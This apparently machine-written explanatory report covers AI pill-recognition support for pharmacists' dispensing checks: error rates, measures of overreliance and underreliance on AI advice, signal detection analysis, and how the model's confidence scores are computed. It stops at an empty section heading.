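# Designing AI decision support for pharmacists' dispensing checks: confidence displays and accept, reject or unsure options

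## What pharmacists check before dispensing, and where AI advice fits

Product verification is the check that the medicine in a filled container matches the one prescribed. Just before the medicine leaves the pharmacy, a pharmacist usually compares the tablets or capsules in the bottle with a reference picture on a screen. A container with the wrong product is called a misfill. Researchers have trained artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise pills from a photograph, and this software can advise the pharmacist to accept or reject a fill. The advice is usually right. The difficulty for designers is that when it is wrong, a pharmacist who has learned to trust the software may approve a misfill they would have caught without it.

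### From order entry to the patient

To fill a prescription for thirty tablets of trazodone 50 mg, an antidepressant, a member of staff types the order into the pharmacy's computer, which prints a label. Someone fetches a stock bottle from the shelf by its National Drug Code (NDC), the US identifier for a specific drug product, strength and package, then counts the tablets into the labelled vial. A pharmacist looks at the contents and either approves the vial for release or rejects it, in which case the filling starts again. Zheng, Rowell and colleagues set out this sequence in *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (2023), for focus groups in which eight pharmacists discussed where it goes wrong.

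The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Pharmacy Practice* (2024), the state's rules for pharmacies, divides the final check into three parts: confirming that the label is correct, that the product is correct, and that a pharmacist has completed a drug utilization review. In this clinical review, the pharmacist checks the patient's record for allergies, interactions, duplicate treatments, an unreasonable dose or signs of misuse. Different people may do the three parts, even in different buildings. A central pharmacy can fill and verify vials for another pharmacy, but it may do the clinical review only if the two share a computer system that holds the patient's medication profile.

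So a vial can pass one check and fail the other. It may contain the trazodone that was ordered when this patient should never take trazodone, or the order may be sensible and the vial may contain a different drug. This report is about product verification. AI that works from a photograph of pills has no information about the patient, so it can't help with the clinical check. It also can't help at the till, where staff sometimes hand a correctly filled prescription to the wrong patient. *Open the Bag to Catch Errors at the Point of Sale* (Pharmacy Times, 2016) cites a study by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US body that collects error reports, which found that this happens with about one in every 1,000 prescriptions.

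### What a barcode scan catches

Many pharmacies already have an automated check on the product. When staff scan the stock bottle, the computer compares its barcode with the drug and strength in the patient's profile, as the American Pharmacists Association's *Scan bar codes to catch and prevent product selection errors* explains. This catches the most common error, picking up a neighbouring bottle, but only if staff scan every bottle. In one case that the association describes, a patient needed more than one manufacturer's bottle of lamotrigine extended-release 200 mg and went home with a mixture of 200 mg and 300 mg bottles. ISMP advises scanning each package or container that goes into a prescription, according to the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP).

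Even a complete scan checks only the package's barcode, so it can miss the wrong pills if they were already inside. Pharmacies put uncollected prescriptions back on the shelf, and these "return-to-stock" vials are a known hazard. NABP describes one that held oxycodone with acetaminophen and probably sat among bottles of hydrocodone with acetaminophen. Neither the technician nor the pharmacist noticed the different medicine and NDC, and the tablets looked too alike to reveal the mistake. In April 2026, Pharmacist's Letter's *Don’t Let Return-to-Stocks Become “Return-to-Risk”* described a case in which the same two products were put together on a counting machine with a camera. The camera missed the difference, and the patient took a dose before noticing.

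Dispensing robots can give out the wrong drug if someone loads them incorrectly. In *Safeguarding the filling process using automated dispensing technology*, the American Pharmacists Association describes a case in which someone refilled a robot's trazodone cassette from two bottles, one of which held topiramate, an epilepsy drug. The same company made both drugs, and the bottles and tablets looked nearly identical. A pharmacist verifying a trazodone prescription noticed that the vial seemed to contain two different drugs, and no patient received it.

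Someone should check the pills themselves before dispensing, because once a misfill leaves the pharmacy, the patient is the next person who could catch it. *Mixup Beyond Medication Label*, a commentary by Pervanas and VanValkenburgh, describes a misfill that reached a patient without diabetes, who had episodes of low blood sugar. His family brought in twelve medicines, none labelled as a diabetes drug. A hospital resident looked up the code on each pill and found glimepiride, which lowers blood sugar, in a bottle labelled as the blood-pressure drug doxazosin.

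### From the open bottle to the photograph

The pharmacists in Zheng and colleagues' focus groups described the visual check as a demanding short-term memory task. They memorise the colour, shape, size and markings of the reference pill, then open the vial and compare. Some use magnification and extra light. Interruptions and long shifts tire them. The check is also harder because different strengths of one drug may carry similar imprints, and a single drug product may have several NDCs.

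Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* that most pharmacists still check a physical bottle, but that the industry is moving towards images of filled bottles. Both checks require the same kind of judgement, but a pharmacist can tip a physical bottle and turn a tablet over, whereas a photograph shows only the faces that landed upwards. The study tracked the eyes of 30 pharmacists during simulated checks. Without AI help, they spent a median of 0.80 seconds looking at the photograph of the fill and another 0.44 seconds on the reference image. Any added display has to compete for attention within that short time.

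The person looking need not be a pharmacist either. Some US states let a trained technician verify what another technician has filled. Wisconsin's conditions are strict:

- The candidate must check at least 500 products over at least five separate days with 99.8% accuracy, which allows one mistake in 500, while a pharmacist audits every check.
- After that a pharmacist audits at least 5% of the technician's work. A technician whose accuracy over twelve months falls below 99.8% must qualify again.
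- Nobody may verify a product that they prepared themselves.

These rules matter for AI because they show what one regulator demands before it lets anyone other than a pharmacist answer the product question.

### How often errors happen

Two error rates recur in this literature, 1.5% and 2.4% of prescriptions. The first comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of community pharmacy error rates in the USA* (Campbell, Patel and colleagues, 2018), which pooled nine studies from 1993 to 2015. Tsai and colleagues give the second for community pharmacies and credit it to *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy* (Um, Clough and Tan, 2024), a worldwide review of 62 studies. That review's overall rate is 1.6% across hospital, community and other settings, but it also analysed settings separately, so the 2.4% is presumably its community figure.

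Differences in country and period explain part of the gap, but method probably explains more. When Campbell and colleagues grouped the US studies by how researchers looked for errors, the error rate was 37.1% for secret shoppers who presented test prescriptions, 1.8% for observers in the pharmacy, 0.5% for reviews of records and 0.1% where staff reported on themselves. One records study supplied 97% of the prescriptions in the pool. It counted only mix-ups between drugs with similar names, inferred from patients' diagnoses, and found 43 in 1,420,091 prescriptions. Leaving it out raises the pooled rate from 1.5% to 2.5%, a larger change than the gap between 1.5% and 2.4%.

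Studies also use different denominators to calculate error rates. Most of the studies in Um and colleagues' review divided errors by dispensed items, but seven used doses and five used patients. A later review, *Medication errors in community pharmacies* (2025), found 18 studies that did not specify a denominator.

For anyone designing a checking tool, the more important matter is whether a rate counts errors before the pharmacist's check or after it.

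| Figure | What it counts | Before or after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (Campbell and colleagues) | Dispensing errors of all kinds, US community and outpatient pharmacies | Mostly after; the audits and self-reports may include some errors that staff caught |
| 1.7% (a 50-pharmacy study in the same pool) | Errors that observers found | After; observers recorded errors that staff corrected as "near-errors" |
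| 1.6% (Um and colleagues) | "True dispensing errors", all settings worldwide | After, on the usual meaning of the phrase |
| 2.4% (Tsai and colleagues, from the same review) | The same, community pharmacies | After, on the same reading |
| 0.1% (Pharmacy Times) | Right medicine, wrong patient | After, at the point of sale |

The distinction between errors and near-errors in the 50-pharmacy study comes from a summary by The Center for Health Design. Official reports give far lower error rates than any in the table. Swedish law requires pharmacies to report dispensing errors, and *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors* gives a rate of 14.99 per 100,000 items for December 2007, about a hundredth of the US pooled rate. This gap reflects how errors are reported more than how accurately Swedish pharmacists dispense.

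These figures mainly count errors that got through. None gives the share of vials that are misfills when they reach the pharmacist, which determines how often a good checking tool should advise "reject". They also mix misfills with wrong labels and wrong quantities, which pill recognition would not find. The American Public Health Association wrote in a 2024 policy document that the field lacks a clear understanding of even the types and frequency of dispensing errors.

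The figures for time and volume are a little firmer. Tsai and colleagues report, citing other studies, that pharmacists spend 30% to 48% of their working time verifying and dispensing, at a cost of $38,823 to $62,117 per pharmacist per year. Both ranges cover all verifying and dispensing work, and looking at the pills is only part of that. Pharmacy Times reports one wrong-patient error per 1,000 prescriptions and seven such errors a month at the average US pharmacy, which implies about 7,000 prescriptions a month, or 1,600 a week. A pharmacy open sixty hours a week would therefore dispense one every two and a quarter minutes. At an error rate of 1.5%, about 24 of the week's prescriptions would be dispensed with an error.

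### Pill-recognition AI, and how people lean on it

Pill-recognition software takes a photograph of the filled vial, predicts which NDC the pills belong to, and gives a probability for that prediction. If the predicted NDC doesn't match the one on the prescription, the software advises the pharmacist to reject the vial. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) used a model trained on 432,974 photographs of 352 products, all from a US mail-order pharmacy where a robot counts the pills, fills the vials and photographs the contents. The model is right 98.5% of the time, which means it makes seven or eight mistakes in 500, where Wisconsin allows a technician one. The comparison is loose, because naming a product is harder than accepting or rejecting it, and because most vials are filled correctly, so most of the model's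 mistakes would be false alarms. Still, it suggests why the developers present the software as an adviser to the pharmacist. Among the model's errors in the 300 images chosen for the experiment, 93% confused pills of the same colour and shape, so the software tends to fail on look-alikes that people also confuse.

Overreliance, one of two ways people can misuse AI advice, means following wrong advice when one's own check could have caught the error. Suppose that software had passed the vial of mixed trazodone and topiramate, and the pharmacist had clicked "accept" because of it. That would have been overreliance, since she did catch the error when she looked at the tablets unaided. If the tablets had been indistinguishable, nobody at the screen could have prevented the error. A fair measure of reliance has to distinguish these two cases.

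Underreliance is disregarding AI advice when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong. NABP describes a real case that involved a barcode scanner instead of AI. Staff had put the label for Jakafi 5 mg on a bottle of Jakafi 15 mg. The scanner raised an alert, but the pharmacist assumed that the scan had failed and overrode it. His assumption had some basis, since alerts at that pharmacy had often fired only because a product's barcode was missing from the computer. Tsai and colleagues use the term algorithmic aversion for distrust that sets in after people see a system make mistakes, and false alarms readily cause it.

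Much overreliance comes from automation bias, which Tsai and colleagues describe as the assumption that an automated system performs consistently when it does not. A pharmacist who has seen several hundred correct green ticks may start relying on the ticks instead of reading the pill imprints. When the vial is filled correctly, this does no harm and does not appear in the error figures, so it can go unnoticed for a long time.

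Vigilance is the ability to stay focused and alert over a long period. It declines with time on task, so a pharmacist near the end of a twelve-hour shift may pass a vial of oxycodone labelled as hydrocodone that she would have stopped in the morning. Psychologists disagree about whether the cause is overload, the mindlessness that comes with repetitive work, or fatigue. If it is overload, AI that takes over some of the comparing should help, as Tsai and colleagues hope. But if it is monotony, an AI that is nearly always right could make the decline worse by leaving the pharmacist with even less to do.

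### What is in use in 2026

Cameras are already used in dispensing, as in the mail-order robot and the counting machine. There is much less evidence that AI advises pharmacists on the resulting images in everyday practice. Wisconsin's rules do provide for "automated technology product verification", but they do so in the subchapter on institutional pharmacies, and the term could also cover machines that don't recognise pills. ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Community Pharmacy* (2025) recommends wider barcode scanning and better use of technology for return-to-stock medicines, but none of its eight headings mentions recognising pills from images.

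Independent research supports this. Tsai and colleagues cite a systematic review that found computerised decision support for prescribing, administering and monitoring medicines, but none for dispensing. Only one of the eight pharmacists in Zheng and colleagues' focus groups had ever verified a prescription remotely from images. None of these sources reports how many pharmacies use pill-recognition AI, so the extent of its use in 2026 is unknown.

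The experiments with pharmacists come from one group at the University of Michigan. The latest, which Kim and colleagues published in September 2026, still used simulated prescriptions in a web browser. In that experiment and the one by Tsai and colleagues, 24 of every 100 vials were misfills, and the researchers had lowered the AI's accuracy to 79% by selecting more of its errors. A pharmacist at work would see misfills and AI errors far less often, and would have far more time to stop expecting them.

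## Deciding which errors matter and how to measure overreliance

A vial is either correctly filled or misfilled, and the AI's advice about it is either right or wrong. These four cases have very different consequences if the pharmacist follows the advice.

| Fill | AI advice | What happens if the pharmacist follows it | Vials per 100 in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accept (right) | The patient gets the right medicine, with no extra work | 60 |
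| Correct | Reject (wrong: a false rejection) | Staff refill a good vial and the patient waits | 16 |
| Misfilled | Reject (right) | Staff refill the vial before it reaches the patient | 22 |
| Misfilled | Accept (wrong: a false approval) | The patient goes home with the wrong medicine | 2 |

Lester, Rowell and colleagues chose the counts in the last column for a randomised trial at the University of Michigan, reported in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025). Each of the 30 pharmacists checked 100 simulated vials with AI advice and another 100 without it.

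A false rejection takes up time even when the pharmacist overrules it, because she has to look again. If false rejections are frequent, she may start to dismiss the warnings, as the pharmacist with the mislabelled Jakafi did. A false approval does no harm if she catches it, but if she misses it, it is worse than a false rejection, and how much worse depends on the drug.

Developers usually report how often the model names the right NDC, which differs slightly from how often its advice is right. In Lester and colleagues' trial, the AI named the wrong product for 21 vials in 100 but gave wrong advice on 18. The other three were misfills. The AI misidentified the pills, but the product it named didn't match the prescription either, so "reject" was the right advice. Evaluators should count errors in the advice, since that is what the pharmacist acts on.

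### How accuracy can rise while more misfills get through

In a hypothetical pharmacy, pharmacists check 1,000 vials, of which 20 are misfills. Without AI support, they reject 17 of the misfills and wrongly reject 49 of the 980 correct fills. They are right about 948 vials, or 94.8%.

The pharmacy then installs an AI, Tool A. With its help, the pharmacists wrongly reject only 10 correct fills, but they catch only 14 misfills. They are now right about 984 vials, or 98.4%. Overall accuracy clearly improves, and the staff would probably like the tool because they have 39 fewer correctly filled vials to refill, but six patients go home with the wrong medicine instead of three.

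This can happen because correct fills outnumber misfills by 49 to one, so a small gain among the correct fills outweighs a large loss among the misfills. The rarer misfills are, the less they affect overall accuracy. Lester and colleagues' trial shows a mild form of this. Pharmacists caught fewer of the falsely approved misfills with the display that had the higher overall accuracy, though each pharmacist saw only two of these misfills.

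An evaluation should therefore separately report the share of misfills the pharmacist rejects (*misfills caught*) and the share of correct fills she accepts (*correct fills accepted*). In the invented pharmacy, these were 85% and 95% without the tool, and 70% and 99% with it. Neither rate changes just because misfills become rarer, so both carry over from an experiment to a pharmacy more easily than overall accuracy does. Pharmacists may still behave differently when misfills are rare, which no formula can correct for.

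### Telling better discrimination from more caution

Even these two rates need to be interpreted together, because a pharmacist can catch more misfills simply by rejecting more vials. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions made on noisy evidence, has separate measures for how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily they give a particular answer.

For product verification, call the rejection of a misfill a hit and the rejection of a correct fill a false alarm. H is the share of misfills that the pharmacist rejects, and F is the share of correct fills that she rejects. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the two formulas as:

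d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.85) is 1.04 and Z(0.05) is −1.64. Sensitivity, d', is zero for someone who guesses and rises as they get better at telling misfills from correct fills. The criterion, c, reflects how much evidence of a mismatch the pharmacist wants before she rejects. It is positive if she leans towards accepting and negative if she leans towards rejecting.

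For the pharmacists working alone, H is 0.85 and F is 0.05. So d' = 1.04 − (−1.64) = 2.68, and c = −0.5 × (1.04 − 1.64) = 0.30. The table adds Tool A and two more invented tools.

| | Misfills caught (of 20) | Correct fills rejected (of 980) | Overall accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 17 | 49 | 94.8% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Tool A | 14 | 10 | 98.4% | 2.84 | 0.90 |
| Tool B | 19 | 147 | 85.2% | 2.68 | −0.30 |
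| Tool C | 19 | 49 | 95.0% | 3.29 | 0.00 |

Tools B and C both raise the number of misfills caught to 19. Tool B makes pharmacists more willing to reject vials but no better at telling misfills from good vials, and 147 good vials go back for refilling. The manager might have got the same result without software by telling everyone to be more suspicious. With Tool C, pharmacists catch more misfills because they are better at telling them from good vials, and there are no extra refills. However, overall accuracy with Tool C is only 0.2 percentage points higher than when pharmacists work alone, and well below accuracy with Tool A.

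Tool A shows why d' is not enough alone. Sensitivity went up a little, and the danger appears only in the criterion, which tripled.

Z is infinite when a rate is 0% or 100%, and a pharmacist who sees only a handful of misfills will often catch all of them. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of misfills and correct fills. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out methods for the calculation in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. The simple formulas also assume that the evidence varies as much among misfills as among correct fills. That assumption may not hold for pills, since some misfills are obvious and others are almost invisible.

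Benk and Miller's experiment found a shift in c that accuracy did not reveal. They asked 290 people in the UK to look at sets of 16 words and judge whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and one group could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. But c was lower by 0.19 to 0.34 in the groups with a recommendation than in the group without AI, so people in those groups needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. People who knew more about the task had a higher d', but their knowledge made no difference to c. The experiment shows that an evaluator who looks only at accuracy could miss such a shift, but it can't predict which way a pharmacist's criterion would move, because the participants were lay people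 doing word puzzles, with 20 trials each.

### Working out whether the advice caused the error

A pharmacist who passes a misfill that the AI approved may not have relied on the AI, since she might have missed the error anyway if the tablets looked alike. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a measure based only on agreement can't separate reliance from cases where the person's own judgement matched the AI's. To separate them, evaluators need to know what the pharmacist would have answered without the AI.

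The most direct way to measure overreliance is to ask the pharmacist for an answer before showing the AI's advice, then let them change their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used this method. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for most of the measures below.

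| Measure | Calculation | Needs a first answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | Final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all cases with wrong advice | No |
| Switch rate | Answers changed to match the AI's ÷ all cases where the first answer differed from the AI's | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice | Yes |
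| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice | Yes |

Overreliance in the strict sense is the share of right first answers that the person gives up for wrong advice, or one minus the previous measure. The switch rate is cruder because it counts switches that fix an error together with switches that create one.

The choice of measure can greatly change how much overreliance a study finds. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice that the researchers had made wrong for five of the images. Counting every wrong final answer given after wrong advice as overreliance gives a rate of 56%, or 625 of 1,115 decisions. But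 in 543 of those 625, the dermatologist had already been wrong before seeing the advice. Counting only the cases where the dermatologist was right at first and then switched to a wrong answer gives 14%, or 82 of 569.

Underreliance was the bigger problem in that experiment. When the dermatologists were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). The scoring may explain part of this. Dermatologists answered on a slider, and answers near the middle counted as wrong, so some of the "wrong" first answers probably expressed doubt.

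*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula that connects these rates to the accuracy of the person and the AI together:

Joint accuracy = pH × pAI + pH × (1 − pAI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − pH) × pAI × HR

Here pH and pAI are the accuracy of the human alone and of the AI. HR, or relative AI reliance, is how often a person who is wrong takes right advice. FAR, or overreliance in the strict sense, is how often a person who is right takes wrong advice. With the dermatologists' figures (0.639, 0.792, 0.10 and 0.144), the formula gives 64.9%, which matches their score. If they had taken right advice half the time instead of a tenth, with everything else the same, they would have reached about 76%.

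The fit is so close partly because Küper and colleagues picked the AI's errors at random, so the AI was no more likely to fail on the lesions that the dermatologists got wrong. The formula assumes this independence, which is doubtful in pill recognition because the AI and the pharmacist tend to confuse the same look-alikes. Both would then be wrong about more vials, and the pharmacist could not correct those errors by choosing well between their own answer and the AI's.

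*Beyond AI advice* also applies d' and c to the advice itself, with correct advice as the signal to detect. A negative c then means a readiness to accept the AI's advice, whereas in the vial calculation it means a readiness to reject the vial. Anyone who reports c should say which decision it describes.

Asking for a first answer makes the pharmacist look properly before she sees the advice, which may itself reduce overreliance, so the result may not hold for a tool that shows its advice from the start. To evaluate that kind of tool, pharmacists can check the same vials, or equally difficult ones, without AI. Suppose the AI in Tool A wrongly approved six misfills and the pharmacists passed all six, following the wrong advice 100% of the time. If pharmacists without AI would have missed three of the same six, the advice caused only half of the errors. The comparison has to use similar vials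 because the AI's mistakes are not a random sample of misfills. If they are mostly look-alikes, an unaided miss rate from easier misfills will make the AI seem more harmful than it is. This method gives an average and can't show which particular errors were due to reliance.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

An early study of people who dispense medicines illustrates how much a measure of overreliance depends on the comparison used. In *Understanding how the use of AI decision support tools affect critical thinking*, Salim, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied eight dispensers from licensed drug shops in Tanzania. Each read ten descriptions of patients on a tablet and picked the most likely of four diagnoses, so the task did not involve checking pills. The tablet then displayed an answer presented as an AI's, and the dispenser could change hers. There was no AI, only a program that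 picked at random among the answers she had not chosen. The interviewer afterwards gave a "correct" answer designed to support the program's.

The dispensers switched to the AI's answer in 20 of the 80 cases, or 25%. Salim and colleagues consider this very high, given that the program offered no explanation. One dispenser made seven of the 20 switches, and another never switched. The dispensers' first answers were right only 31% of the time, so many of the switches must have replaced one wrong answer with another. The switch rate shows that some dispensers would defer to an unexplained answer, but it doesn't measure how often they gave up a correct one.

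Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, included an unaided comparison. They gave 120 Australian medical students nine simulated prescribing tasks, each with one harmful mistake hidden in the list of medicines. In three tasks, the software correctly alerted students to the mistake. In another three, it gave no alert for the mistake and warned against a safe medicine instead. The remaining three tasks had no alerts.

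| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the harmful mistake | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

A missing alert corresponds to a false approval, and a needless warning to a false rejection. Missing alerts added 28.7 percentage points to the students' error rate, and needless warnings added 56.9 points. The right-hand column alone, at about three-quarters, overstates how often the students blindly followed the software, because they missed half the mistakes anyway. The students made these errors even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and had given them easy access to a drug reference.

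The two faults always occurred together, which is a weakness of the design. The false warning may have drawn attention away from the real mistake, in which case some of the 28.7 points reflect distraction rather than overreliance. The students also had little experience of prescribing. Lyell and colleagues expected interruptions and longer medicine lists to increase overreliance, but found no significant effect of either. They suggest that the half-finished order on the screen helped people resume the task after an interruption. Pharmacists, who complain of interruptions, may not always have such a cue.

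More recent studies of diagnosis have had similar results, though many did not include a comparison without AI. The most striking figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. These gaps include both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, so they overstate how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with no AI.

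The same caution applies to *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), in which clinicians reached the right diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the software on, but their confidence did not track the software's accuracy.

Experience seems to help people resist wrong AI advice, but not reliably. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), a study of ear infections, reported a ratio in which values above 1 meant that the AI was leading people towards wrong diagnoses. The ratio was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years' experience. The experienced doctors were also less likely than the students to stick to their own wrong answers. Küper and colleagues, however, found that more experienced dermatologists relied less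 on the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. An experienced pharmacist might therefore resist false approvals but also dismiss correct warnings, which is a reason to report both kinds of error separately for junior and senior staff.

How common overreliance is across healthcare remains unclear. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that 10 of 57 studies described overreliance or related biases. That proportion doesn't measure prevalence, because researchers can't observe clinicians following wrong advice if their study never gives any. The review also found that some clinicians dismissed alerts, and that others' trust fell sharply after they saw an error, even though the system was performing as expected.

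### Why a trust score can't stand in for reliance

Trust questionnaires are easy to run, but they measure a person's attitude to the system, while reliance is what the person does with a particular piece of advice. A good trust score therefore doesn't show that people use the system safely. Raees and Papangelis note that either can occur without the other. For example, someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or depend on one they don't much trust. In Küper and colleagues' data, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far dermatologists moved towards the AI's answer.

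A high score also doesn't mean that the system is reliable. The Tanzanian dispensers rated their tablet's reliability at 4.5 out of 5, even though it was choosing diagnoses at random. The interviewer's "correct" answers had given them good reason to believe it was reliable.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured both attitude and behaviour. In this pilot study, 59 nurses and nine physicians judged 21 fictional cases, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Trust was scored on a seven-point scale from three questions, one of which asked how likely the clinicians were to act on the advice. They trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones before being told which were wrong, so on average they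 did notice a problem. They still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, exactly half.

They also rejected 16.5% of the right recommendations, or 13.2% without the 50 missing answers that the researchers had coded as rejections. With the original coding, d' for telling right advice from wrong is about 0.98 and c is about −0.49, so the clinicians had some ability to discriminate but leaned clearly towards accepting. Because they never judged the cases without the recommendations, we cannot tell how many of the 374 acceptances were overreliance and how many were cases they would have got wrong anyway.

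Lester and colleagues asked pharmacists to rate their trust in the AI's advice from 0 to 100 after every vial they checked with it. If a new display raises that rating, the pharmacists may have become better at recognising good advice, or they may just be more willing to accept all of it. The only way to distinguish these is to compare their decisions on vials where the AI was wrong with unaided checks of similar vials.

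## Producing a confidence estimate for a pill image

A pill-recognition model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the product it predicts. The University of Michigan experiments with pharmacists all used the same model, so their findings about showing confidence depend on how that model computes it.

### From the photograph to a product code

The mail-order pharmacy's robot took the photographs for the model over one year. Each shows an open vial from above and is labeled with the NDC of the product the robot was filling. In *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model*, which covers an earlier version of the model, Lester, Li and colleagues (2021) dropped the last two digits of the eleven-digit code. Those digits identify only the quantity in the manufacturer's package, which a picture of loose tablets doesn't show. In that work, an NDC therefore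 means one manufacturer's version of a drug, at one strength and in one dosage form.

The group's papers describe the whole collection, 432,974 photographs of 352 products, as training data, but *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) lists 260,119 training images, about 60% of the total. The developers presumably kept the rest for tuning and testing. The number of photographs per product ranges from 3 to 12,105, with a median of 540. If the developers used 60% of each product's photographs for training, a product with three photographs had only one or two in the training set. Tsai and colleagues give the model's overall accuracy as 98.46%.

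The model is a ResNet-34, a widely used image network with 34 layers. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers to combinations of them, such as a letter pressed into a tablet. In *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues (2022) trained a network of this type on a smaller, public set of 13,955 vial photographs covering 20 products. They took a network already trained on other images and replaced its last layer with a new one for the 20 products. They trained that layer alone for ten rounds, then all the layers for another twenty. Each time the network received a photograph, they cropped it slightly at random, shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels and rotated it by a random number of quarter-turns, so that the network would not depend on how the pills lay. The finished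 network made 11 errors on 2,786 test photographs, an accuracy of 99.61%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the larger model's accuracy, because choosing among 20 products is easier than choosing among 352.

The last layer produces a score, z, for each product. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(product k) = exp(z_k) ÷ [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_352)]

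Zheng and colleagues explain that the software compares the predicted product with the prescribed one and also looks up the imprint, colour, shape and score line of both in Pillbox, a database from the US National Library of Medicine. The match plot therefore compares two database entries. A green tick beside "imprint" means that the two products have the same imprint on record, but the software may have made its prediction without reading the imprint in the image.

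### Fifty predictions for one photograph

An ordinary network always gives the same probabilities for the same photograph. The Michigan model varies them through dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's connections. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to stop the network from depending too much on a few connections. The Michigan model keeps it on after training, so each pass through the network gives slightly different probabilities. The software makes 50 passes, a number Tsai and colleagues chose to balance computing time against precision. It averages the 50 sets of probabilities, predicts the product with the highest average, and uses that average as its confidence.

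The following example uses five passes. Chen and colleagues' set includes trazodone 100 mg, glipizide 10 mg (which lowers blood sugar) and allopurinol 100 mg (for gout). All three are round white tablets, 10 or 11 mm wide. The table gives invented probabilities for three photographs, in the order trazodone / glipizide / allopurinol.

| Pass | Photograph A | Photograph B | Photograph C |
|---|---|---|---|
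| 1 | 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.90 / 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.50 / 0.33 / 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.95 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.15 / 0.80 / 0.05 | 0.51 / 0.31 / 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.49 / 0.33 / 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.96 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.30 / 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.94 / 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.65 / 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.34 / 0.18 |
| Average | 0.96 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.32 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.32 / 0.18 |
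| Spread for trazodone (standard deviation) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The model predicts trazodone for all three photographs. For A, the passes agree and the confidence is 0.96. For B, the highest probability in each pass averages 0.73, but the passes disagree about which drug it is, so the average for trazodone is only 0.50. The confidence after averaging can never exceed the average of the highest probabilities in each pass, and it falls furthest below that when the passes disagree.

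If the prescription is for trazodone, the software advises "accept" for all three vials, even though it estimates only a 0.50 probability of trazodone for B and C. If the prescription is for glipizide, it advises "reject". For B, it reports a confidence of 0.50, which is the probability that the tablets are trazodone. The pharmacist wants to know whether they are glipizide, and the probability that they are not is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68.

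The group's papers differ on what the 50 values in the confidence histogram mean. Tsai and colleagues describe them as the likelihood that the predicted product matches the prescribed one. Zheng and colleagues, and Kim, Marshall and colleagues, describe them as probabilities for the predicted product. The second description fits the way the model works. Under that description, a tall peak at the high end for a misfilled vial means that the software assigns a high probability to a product other than the one prescribed. A pharmacist who had learned the first description would read the same peak as strong evidence of a match.

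### Ambiguous photographs and unfamiliar ones

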